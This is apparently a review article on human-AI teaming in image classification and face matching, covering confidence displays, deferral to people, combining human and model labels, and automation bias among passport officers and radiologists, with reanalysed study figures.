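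Trust was highest at the lowest error rates. Ratings of correct readings hardly depended on the error rate, but people rated wrong readings as slightly more correct when errors were common. The average rating of a wrong reading was 1.23 with 3% errors, 1.93 with 30% and 1.99 with 60%. If these ratings carry over to decisions, people would reject an error most firmly when errors are rarest, the reverse of the prevalence effect.

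That is weak evidence, though. In a set of 30 pictures, 3% is a single error, so the average may depend on which digit was misread. Almost everyone can read digits, and even at the highest error rate participants clearly disagreed with the wrong readings. Showing similar digits from the training data as an explanation also made wrong readings seem a little more correct (1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment) without changing overall trust. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also reports only ratings. Participants rated the AI worse the more often it missed a person.

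### Three classifiers, with and without confidence

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, measured the decisions of 135 participants, who each classified 192 pictures. The pictures showed everyday things from 16 classes, such as bears, bottles and trucks, and most were distorted by visual noise. For each picture, participants chose a class, saw the classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct answer.

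All three classifiers were versions of VGG-19, a network from 2014. The researchers did not adapt Classifier A to the noisy pictures, and it was far less accurate than people. They trained Classifier B on such pictures briefly, which brought it to about human accuracy, and Classifier C for longer, which made it more accurate than people. Each participant worked with one classifier throughout. Of the participants, 66 saw the classifier's confidence in each of the 16 classes, displayed in shades of green, and the other 69 saw only its top-1 label.

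With every classifier and both displays, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones. People alone were already more accurate than Classifier A, so teams with Classifier A must have beaten it too. Teams with Classifier B probably beat it as well. Classifier C was more accurate than people alone, so the improvement doesn't show whether teams beat it. The paper plots the accuracies as curves, and its statistical tests compare the two displays, not teams against classifiers.

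| Classifier | Accuracy compared with people | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence is shown | Odds of switching answers when confidence is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well below | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B | Similar | No significant change | 41% higher |
| C | Better | 14% higher | 30% lower |

If 70% of final answers were right without the confidence display, these odds would mean that about 64% were right with it for Classifier A and 73% for Classifier C. Showing confidence made people follow the worst classifier more and the best one less. People still became more accurate with Classifier C, presumably because they could ignore its advice when its displayed confidence was low.

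Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think Classifier A's scores misled people because they were the worst calibrated of the three. The experiment cannot separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy, because A was also the least accurate. The confidence display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the plain display did not, so part of the effect may come from seeing the alternatives. Because participants named the object before seeing any advice, the results do not translate directly into *h* and *r*.

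### Percentages, bars and coloured borders

Both rates can be calculated for an earlier experiment by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*. They asked 74 people, mostly students, to keep or replace 160 labels from AlexNet, a 2012 network. Half the labels were wrong. In half the trials, participants saw only a cropped and blurred version of the picture.

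| Picture shown to the participant | *h* | *r* | Break-even accuracy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 86.9% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Cropped and blurred | 60.2% | 68.7% | 63.3% |

*Own calculation.

With clear pictures, people caught nearly all the errors but also replaced 13% of the correct labels. If the aim is to accept and reject correctly, that would be too many for a network that is right 90% of the time, because accepting every label would lead to fewer wrong decisions.

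Each participant worked with four displays: no confidence score; a red, yellow or green label; a percentage; and a bar chart of the five most likely labels. The display made little difference to decisions. People accepted between 45% and 47% of labels with each one, and there was no sign that any display helped them tell correct labels from wrong ones. Average trust ratings also varied little, from 45 to 47 out of 100. Half the participants preferred the bar chart, though it took them almost three seconds longer per picture than the display with no score, which only 7% preferred.

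The trust ratings also understated how well people could tell correct labels from wrong ones. With clear pictures, participants accepted 87% of correct labels and 7% of wrong ones, but their average trust rating was 72 after a correct label and 24 after a wrong one. They were supposed to rate their trust over the whole experiment, so one label should not have changed the rating much.

Researchers connected with the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a faster task, in which people monitor a grid of 15 labelled pictures and correct the mistakes. A green border means the model's confidence is at least 80%, and a yellow border means it is lower. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), 130 people had 15 seconds to check each grid of cats and dogs, in which about three labels were wrong. One group worked with a calibrated model, and the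 other with a model that showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong.

Participants approved or overrode the model's labels, but in this paper Meyers and colleagues analysed only what participants wrote about the model afterwards. Those with the calibrated model wrote far more often than the others that it was accurate when it was confident, and they complained less often that it was unreliable. For evidence on decisions, the researchers cite companion studies in which people with calibrated models performed better and decided faster.

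Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, measured both the decisions and stated trust of another 130 people. Five of the 15 labels in each grid were wrong, and all five had yellow borders. Participants corrected an average of 4.57 of the five (*r* = 91%) when the errors were mislabelled cats and dogs, and 4.25 (*r* = 85%) when they were other animals, such as squirrels, that the model had never learned to recognise. The two groups reported practically the same willingness to rely on the model.

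Automatically rejecting every yellow label would have caught all the errors. People had only 18 seconds per grid, and many spent part of that time on green labels. One participant had noticed that only the low-confidence labels were wrong but still checked everything. The score counts corrected errors but not correct labels that people changed, so it gives no value for *h*.

### A classifier that asks for help

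*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person for help. The system has two versions, both 80% accurate on pictures of ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. One takes its confidence from the softmax score and the other from a second network, trained to output 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

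For each picture, the participant sees whether the classifier is requesting help and has five seconds to decide whether to name the object. The label and the confidence score appear only afterwards. The system estimates the participant's trust from past behaviour and adjusts its requests. If the participant ignores a request, for example, the system becomes less likely to make later ones.

The first of two rounds involved eight employees of HRL Laboratories, where the system was developed. Each judged 50 pictures with either version, and the classifier was wrong on about ten of the pictures.

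| | Softmax score | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels that people replaced | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Right decisions on whether to step in* | 71.8% | 87.1% |
| Final-label accuracy | 90% | 95% |

*Own calculation. Always leaving the classifier alone would score 80%.

The result for the softmax version depends on the measure. Judged by whether they intervened at the right moments, people did eight points worse than if they had never intervened, but their final labels were ten points better. Needless interventions did not harm the labels because anyone can recognize a cat or a ship.

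Participants rated their trust after every picture, and the ratings were about 34% higher with the trained version in this round and 52% higher in the second, which had eight different participants. All 16 were engineers and scientists with experience of AI, and the authors have applied for a patent on the system. The experiment also does not show how much people's own judgement contributed, because someone who obeyed every request would presumably have done better with the trained version too.

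### Should displayed confidence be honest?

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez, 2023) cites several lines of evidence that people find it hard to judge from displayed confidence scores when to trust a prediction, even when the scores are calibrated, as designers usually assume they should be.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argued for deliberately distorting the confidence that an AI displays. Using thousands of earlier interactions, they trained a model to predict how people would use AI advice, and then chose the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final human answers. They tested this with hundreds of people on four tasks involving images, text and tabular data. Showing the AI as more confident than it was could improve people's performance, even if the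 original scores were well calibrated.

This makes sense if people give advice too little weight, as they did on average in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, because exaggerated confidence offsets that reluctance. It doesn't help anyone recognise a bad answer, and it would make matters worse for people who already accept too many answers.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating forecasts changes how closely people follow them, using two tasks without images. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided how readily to approve loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's decisions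 followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, describes the perceived value of a probability *p* as

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With the study's value of γ = 0.71, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, so a display would have to show about 97% to make people feel 90%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely with this correction than with calibration alone. Stated trust differed significantly only for a version with random outcomes, which people trusted least.

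Both papers therefore favour displays that overstate high probabilities. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured whether people's final answers improved, while Nizri and colleagues mainly measured how closely decisions followed the forecast, which is desirable only to the extent that the forecast is reliable.

Calibrated scores look more helpful in the results for image classifiers, partly because "calibrated" means something different there. The method that Nizri and colleagues used changes the numbers but keeps the cases in essentially the same order, so it gives people hardly any new information about which predictions are wrong. The calibrated cat-and-dog model and the trained self-assessment gave low scores to errors that had high ordinary scores, and people can use those low scores to spot errors even if the percentages aren't exactly right.

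Exaggerating a network's confidence is riskier when the network makes many mistakes. Harris and colleagues report that, in companion experiments, people performed worst and trusted the model least when its accuracy was low but its displayed confidence was high. They found that displayed confidence mattered less when the model was accurate.

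## Giving the person only the outputs the network is unsure of

A confidence score can inform the person who checks a label, and it can also determine which labels that person sees. The machine accepts every output that scores at or above a threshold T, and a person accepts or rejects the rest. Researchers call this handover "deferral".

Giving the person only the outputs the network is unsure of can raise accuracy even when having them check every output lowers it, because the labels they see are wrong much more often than average. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ResNet-50 is right on 83% of ImageNet pictures, but the paper's tables imply that it is right on only about 37% of those with a confidence score below 0.45. Across all the pictures, a person does better than accepting every label only if they are about five times as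 likely to reject a wrong label as a correct one. Even a coin toss would do better on the low-score pictures, since it is right half the time and accepting every label is right only about 37% of the time.

That is a low bar, since a machine can reject everything below the threshold and be right 63% of the time. A person improves on this filter only if they accept more correct labels than wrong ones:

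a·h > (1 − a)·(1 − r)

Here *a* is the base accuracy among the deferred outputs. When *a* is 37%, the person must be at least 1.7 times as likely to accept a correct label as a wrong one.

The person also never sees the network's confident mistakes. With ResNet-50 and a threshold of 0.45, about 57% of the network's errors have scores above the threshold, so even a person who judged every deferred label correctly would raise the total only to 90.4%.

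### The 2022 shared-work calculation

The same 2022 study estimated what such teams would achieve. Nobody actually worked in one. The researchers reused the answers of participants who had checked labels at all levels of confidence, and combined them with the machine's results:

team accuracy = X·(machine's accuracy at or above T) + (1 − X)·(people's verdict accuracy below T)

X is the share of outputs that the machine keeps. For EMD-Corr on ImageNet at a threshold of 0.45, the machine keeps 86.25% of the outputs and is right on 89.59% of them. People gave the right verdict in 82.59% of the trials below the threshold, so the team scores

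0.8625 × 89.59% + 0.1375 × 82.59% = 77.27% + 11.36% = 88.6%

The main results compare these teams with the machine's own confidence threshold:

| Classifier | ImageNet, machine alone | ImageNet, team | Birds, machine alone | Birds, team | Birds, gain on the same pictures* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% | −0.2 |
| kNN | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% | −1.0 |
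| EMD-Corr | 85.91% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 86.86% | 0.0 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% | +0.5 |
| Average | 85.83% | 87.94% | 86.78% | 86.80% | −0.2 |

*Own calculation in percentage points, from the published results at each threshold.

The average gain is 2.11 points on everyday objects and 0.02 points on birds. The ImageNet figure for EMD-Corr comes from a threshold of 0.35 or 0.40. At 0.45, which fits the machine's figure of 85.91%, the gain would be 2.7 points instead of 2.1.

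The last column compares both policies on the same pictures with the same threshold, because the machine's published scores come from held-out pictures, while the team scores seem to come from all of them. This hardly changes the ImageNet gains, but it turns the tiny average gain on birds into a tiny loss.

### How far the gain can be trusted

The formula gives the machine's part and the people's part their proper shares. But within the people's part, it does not correct the proportions of right and wrong labels. The participants had taken a balanced test, and wrong labels usually have lower scores, so the trials below any threshold contained far too many wrong labels. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

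| Threshold | Labels left to people | Of these, correct in the natural mix* | Correct in the trials | People's right verdicts | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.6% | 29% | 9% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| 0.45 | 11.5% | 37% | 10% | 84.6% | 88.6% |
| 0.65 | 23.4% | 50% | 19% | 80.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.80 | 33.2% | 57% | 21% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 0.95 | 52.6% | 69% | 32% | 76.1% | 86.8% |

*Own calculation from the published accuracies.

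At 0.45, the label was wrong in 408 of the 455 trials. Someone who rejected all 455 without looking would have scored 89.7%, five points more than the participants did. These trials therefore provide little evidence about whether people can recognise the correct labels among the doubtful ones, which is the only way they can improve on the machine's filter.

The trials contain too few correct labels, so the team's score is too low if people judge correct labels better than wrong ones, and too high if they judge them worse. The paper does not give *h* and *r* below the threshold, but 385 right verdicts in 455 trials limit their possible values. The gain over the machine's filter at 0.45 would be about 1.3 points if people accepted half of the correct labels below the threshold, 2.0 if they accepted 70%, and 3.0 if they accepted all of them. The gain would disappear only if they accepted fewer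 than about 12%, so the benefit on everyday objects is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

On birds, the correction probably favours people. In the ResNet-50 trials below 0.55, 298 of 329 labels were wrong, and participants gave the right verdict in only 59% of them. In the natural mix, about 39% of these labels would be correct. If participants accepted 90% of the correct ones, about their rate in the whole test, the team would score 88.2%, 0.6 points above the machine's filter. If they accepted fewer than about 66%, the team would do worse than the filter.

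The choice of threshold also worked against the teams. The researchers picked the value at which the machine's own filter did best, and that filter should reject a label only if it is more likely wrong than right. The threshold for handing a label to a person should be much higher, because a person should check any label that is less likely to be right than the person's verdict. ResNet-50's labels with scores between 0.45 and 0.65 were right about 62% of the time, while people gave the right verdict in 75% of the trials in that range. Leaving these labels to people as well raises the team's score to 90.4%, the highest for any of the twenty thresholds tried. However, picking the best threshold afterwards, on the same answers, makes the result look somewhat too good.

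The researchers claim complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either people or the machine alone. Their figure for people alone is the score on the balanced test, 81.6% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On the natural mix, the same people would score about 89% by checking every label, slightly above the team's published score. The comparison also includes nobody working without the machine, because "people alone" still judged its labels. The calculation does support a saving in work, since on everyday objects people who check about one label in nine are nearly as accurate as people who check them all. On birds, where checking everything would have lowered ResNet-50's score to 83%, deferral avoids almost all of that drop.

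### When people really receive the doubtful pictures

The calculation assumes that people would judge a doubtful label the same way if they saw only doubtful ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a related assumption with pictures from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI system scored each picture for the presence of an animal and deferred those with mid-range scores to a person.

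Past labels from volunteers suggested that deferring some pictures to a person could improve accuracy. On the set used to tune the system, the AI was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%, while always choosing correctly between the two would have reached 99.4%. The researchers chose to defer about 1% of pictures. On the test set, the AI was 97.8% accurate on the pictures it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred.

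They then showed 80 deferred pictures to 198 online participants, who said whether each contained an animal. For each picture, participants learned that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. The AI's predictions were right for exactly half of the pictures.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56%* |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59%* |

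*Own calculation from the published averages.

Participants did better when they were told that the network had deferred, and worse when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the deferral as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers did not measure response times, which might have tested this.

The harm from showing predictions is easier to explain, because wrong predictions could change more answers than correct ones. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 70% of the pictures it got right but on only 45% of those it got wrong. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

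This is a concern for accept-or-reject checks, which always show the machine's label. But the results may not carry over directly, because the participants answered the same yes-or-no question as the AI. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that the pattern will hold for other datasets and levels of expertise.

The pictures the AI was unsure of were also hard for people. When participants did not see the prediction, they were right on 66% of the pictures the AI got right and on about half of those it got wrong, no better than guessing. Given the mix of pictures the AI actually defers, people would be right on about 60% of them, two points more than the AI's own 57.7%. Because only about 1% of pictures are deferred, this adds roughly two right answers per 10,000 pictures. The volunteers' overall accuracy of 96% was a poor guide to how people would do on the most difficult 1%.

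The researchers estimate that deferral would also cut human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three.

### Which cases the machine hands over

Deferral changes the mix of classes a person sees, as well as the difficulty. The galaxy experiment, in which people did worse when most pictures belonged to one class, used pictures that a system had actually deferred. Before that experiment, Pesenti and colleagues studied how deferral produces such unbalanced sets. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training pictures showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. With galaxies, making one class rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred pictures from about half to about 90% for two of the three methods.

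The networks are less sure of classes they have seldom seen, so people are given more of these cases, which is partly what a user would want. But an estimate of human accuracy from an even mix of classes can then be wrong for the deferred cases. The galaxy experiment is one of the few tests of deferral with real participants, but it did not show them the machine's label, so it measured how they classified the images themselves, not how they judged the machine's label.

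A system can also learn when to defer to a person, instead of using a fixed threshold on the confidence score. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on medical images, without human participants. When two learned systems deferred few images, they chose the ones they would have got wrong, but they became much worse at choosing once they deferred around 15% or 40% of the images, depending on the system. Small changes in the threshold sometimes made a learned system defer every image. A fixed threshold on the confidence score may be cruder, but its behaviour is easier to predict.

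### Combining two independent labels

A person can also name the object without seeing the network's label, and a formula can then combine the two answers. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiply two numbers for each possible class *j*:

p(j) ∝ φ(i, j) · m(j)

Here *i* is the person's label, φ(i, j) is how often people say *i* when the true label is *j*, and m(j) is the network's calibrated probability for *j*. The sign ∝ means the products must still be scaled to add up to one.

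Suppose the person says "dog", while the network gives 90% to "bear" and 5% to "dog". If people call 90% of dogs and 10% of bears "dog", multiplying these rates by the network's probabilities gives 0.045 for "dog" and 0.09 for "bear", so the combined answer is "bear", by two to one. If the network had favored "bear" less strongly, the combined answer could have been "dog".

Kerrigan and colleagues tried this on two sets of pictures that people had already labelled, one with 10 classes and the other with 16 classes and added visual noise:

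| Pictures | Person's errors | Network's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (10 classes) | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H (16 classes, with noise) | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination made at least a third fewer errors than the person, even though the network was less accurate than the person in both cases. As few as ten pictures with known answers were enough to set up the formula. Calibration also mattered, because networks with identical labels but different confidence scores gave different results. The formula mostly follows the network when the scores are too extreme and the person when they are too cautious.

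This is stronger evidence of complementarity than the 2022 calculation, because the people worked independently and the output is a final label. But the method requires a person to label every picture, unless someone combines it with deferral. The person must also be able to name the object, which is reasonable to expect with 16 everyday classes but hardly possible for lay people with 200 bird species.

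Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied when pairing a person with a network works better than pairing two people or two networks. They collected almost 29,000 classifications of noisy pictures from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the least noisy pictures, pairs of one person and one network averaged 93.3% accuracy. Their accuracy was 92.8% without the person's confidence rating and 91.1% without the network's scores.

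Pairing a person with a network worked because they made different mistakes. The model's estimate of the correlation between their underlying judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A network less accurate than a person could therefore be a better partner than a second person, but only if the gap in accuracy was fairly small. A large enough gap would have removed the advantage even if their judgements had been completely uncorrelated.

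### How different the mistakes are now

These experiments used network designs from 2012 to 2017, and networks have improved since. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared 58 vision models with 19 people on pictures distorted in unusual ways, for example by covering them with stickers or rebuilding them as mosaics of other photographs. People used to do better than networks on distorted pictures, but in this comparison the best models equalled or outperformed the best human observers. The narrow band implies that a person's label adds less as the network becomes more accurate than the person, even if the two still make different mistakes.

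People and networks still differ in which pictures they get wrong. Researchers often measure this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures coincide only as often as chance predicts. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used it to reanalyse existing data on distorted pictures of 16 everyday classes. One person's mistakes predicted another person's better than almost any model's mistakes did. Models trained on pictures together with text came closest to people, but none matched the agreement between two people.

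Part of this gap may come from differences in accuracy rather than different ways of seeing. Two observers who make very different numbers of errors can't fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that large differences in accuracy at least partly explain earlier reports of low consistency between people and networks.

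Which wrong label the network gives also matters to someone checking labels. Xu and colleagues found that, on mildly distorted pictures, several models often chose the same wrong class as people. If newer models that learn from text and pictures together make more human-like errors, people may catch a smaller share of those errors than they caught with ResNet-50. People did not accept or reject labels in any of these error comparisons, so the size of that effect is unknown.

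## Trained examiners at work, and what pooled studies show

Most people in the experiments so far were volunteers with little to lose from a mistake. Border officers and radiologists check images for a living, and their mistakes can let an impostor into a country or leave a cancer untreated. Experience and high stakes do not reliably make someone a better checker. In five studies of face matching from 2022 to 2026, people helped by an accurate algorithm scored lower on average than the algorithm alone. The medical results are more mixed, and few medical studies report how the machine performs alone.

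### Two faces and two possible answers

In a face-matching task, someone decides whether two faces belong to the same person. An algorithm does this by turning each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, then answering "same" if the two lists are similar enough and "different" otherwise. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. A person's accuracy in accepting or rejecting the algorithm's answers therefore equals the accuracy of the final labels.

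Suppose a person ignores the algorithm and is right about 80% of the pairs, both where the algorithm is right and where it is wrong. Then *h* and *r* are both 0.8, and the break-even accuracy is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, which is the person's own accuracy. Someone who ignores the algorithm therefore improves on it only if they judge faces more accurately than it does. To improve on an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, they have to follow it on some pairs and overrule it on others.

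Strangers' faces are surprisingly hard to match, so few people do it better than a modern algorithm. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In further tests the officers did no better than students, and neither training nor years of service explained why some officers did very well.

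In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, the same research group (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested professionals on the output of real software. They used the program that the passport office uses to find people applying under a second name. It searches more than a million passport photographs and returns the eight faces most like the applicant's. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists.

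| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers, who use the software daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often, but they missed applicants who were in the list as often as everyone else did. The study included only seven examiners, and its results don't show how much of their advantage came from training, talent or working alongside other specialists.

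White and colleagues conclude that such software's benchmark accuracy should be halved to account for its human users. This estimate is rough because real lists very rarely contain a second passport of the applicant. The experiment also has no score for the software alone, because the program always returns eight faces and the user makes the decision. The experiment shows that daily practice did not make reviewers good at this task, but it does not show whether the passport office would do better without them.

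### People with a better algorithm beside them

Later experiments did measure the algorithm alone, but with lay participants. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help. For another 84 pairs, they saw "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different" before giving their own answer. A control group judged both sets without help and did not improve.

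The researchers based the computer's answers on a real network, which had judged all 168 pairs correctly. To give people something to correct, they reversed its answers on its closest calls, so that each half contained one error on a matching pair and one on a non-matching pair. They truthfully told participants that the computer would be right 97.6% of the time. In a second version, participants also saw the similarity score behind each answer.

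Two later studies used the same method with other faces. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, looked at participants' trust in the algorithm. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

| Experiment | People with the algorithm | People alone | People with algorithm | Algorithm alone |
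|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer and score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

Every group did better with the algorithm's help but would have done better still by copying its answers. Comparing only the two middle columns would make all four results look like successes.

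Most of the shortfall came from overruling correct answers. In the first row, the computer was right on 82 of 84 pairs, and the average participant was right on about 70. That participant must have overruled about 12 of the computer's correct answers if they missed both of its errors, or about 14 if they caught both. That is between 14% and 17% of the correct answers. When a computer is right 97.6% of the time, even someone who catches every error will do worse than the computer alone if they overrule more than about 2.4% of its correct answers.

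The 2024 study reports how people did on the algorithm's errors, so both rates can be calculated. Participants rejected about 56% of the wrong answers and accepted 93% of the correct ones. Their break-even accuracy was 89%, so they would have improved on an algorithm that was right 85% of the time, but not on the one in the study. Without the misleading answers, they had judged similar pairs correctly about 78% of the time, so the algorithm's errors led them to misjudge some pairs they would otherwise have got right.

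In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tested whether people catch a computer's errors when the errors should be easy to see. One computer was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. Participants often accepted these errors, and they did no better overall than those whose computer was wrong on difficult pairs. The experiments on combining independent labels showed that a person and a machine that make different mistakes can in principle improve on each other, but much of that advantage disappeared here, where people saw the computer's answer first.

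### A perfect algorithm and one with its own errors

Reversing a network's answers favors people in the comparison, because the real network would have left them few or no errors to correct. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, therefore left the algorithm's answers unchanged. It was right on all 160 pairs, of which only 16 showed two different people. The 110 participants knew that about a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. None of them scored 100%, although they would have if they had agreed with the algorithm on every pair.

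One group saw the similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the second answered "match" more readily and so missed more mismatches. The algorithm had classified all of these pairs correctly. At passport control, the human check would have let in impostors whom the algorithm had correctly flagged.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used an algorithm with real errors, FaceNet, which was right on about 93% of their pairs of faces. In their first experiment, 94 students judged 48 pairs without help and three more sets of 48 with FaceNet's answers. The researchers told them FaceNet was 95% accurate for one set and 70% accurate for another, and gave no figure for the third. Seeing FaceNet's answers improved the students'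 average accuracy, but in all three sets that average stayed below FaceNet's own accuracy.

In the 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, 37 of the 160 participants scored above the algorithm's 95%, and 15 of these made no mistakes. They were somewhat better than average at matching faces without help, and people who trusted the algorithm more also tended to score higher when using it. The researchers suggest selecting staff for these qualities.

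But a short test is a poor way to identify such people. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, between 30 and 40 of the 94 students beat FaceNet on each set they judged with its help, and 30 beat it on the set they judged without help. When an algorithm makes only three or four errors in a set, a person can beat it with a little luck. An employer would need to see the same people beat it repeatedly.

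### How the machine's answer moves people

People overrule good algorithms too often, but they also defer to bad ones. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, isolated the second tendency by using uninformative labels. They gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper, most labelled "same person" or "different people". Each pair had one label in half the booklets and the opposite in the other half.

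Volunteers judged two different people to be the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person", and 17% of the time when it was labelled "different people". The labels shifted the volunteers' cut-off for declaring a match but did not measurably change their ability to tell matches from mismatches (*d′*). Labels that supposedly came from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that such labels have more influence when masks cover part of the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*).

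Psychologists call this tendency automation bias when it leads people to rely on a machine more than they should. Trust strengthens it. In the 2024 study, participants who said they trusted the algorithm rejected 53% of its errors, compared with 67% for those who did not. The trusting group still improved more overall, because accepting more answers helps when 95% of them are right. An employer who trained staff out of this bias without making them better at judging faces could end up with more mistakes.

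A natural remedy is to have people judge first and see the machine's answer afterwards. They then choose which answer to keep, rather than only accepting or rejecting the machine's. Hua and colleagues used this order, and their participants still fell 13 points short of the algorithm. When their first answer differed from the algorithm's, participants switched in about half the cases where the algorithm was right and roughly 40% of those where it was wrong (estimated here from the published counts), which is little better than switching at random.

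The design put participants at a disadvantage, because the faces disappeared from the screen before the algorithm's answer appeared. If they disagreed with the algorithm about a pair, they could not look at it again, as an officer at a desk could. Mueller and colleagues let people look again after a first judgement, but those people still overruled an algorithm that was never wrong.

### Doctors reading scans

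Unlike these participants, radiologists have trained for years on the kind of images they check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right category when suggestion was right | Right category when suggestion was wrong | Total if 70% of suggestions are right* |
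|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

*Own calculation.

Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, but even the most experienced failed to correct more than half of them. Only the most experienced group would have done better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and only by about one point. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show how far a suggestion can mislead a specialist but provide little evidence about any real product.

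Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without a real AI system's predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments, but the patient's clinical history did. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, which is the correlation neglect in the model by Kong and colleagues. Given these habits, the researchers calculated that it is usually best to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

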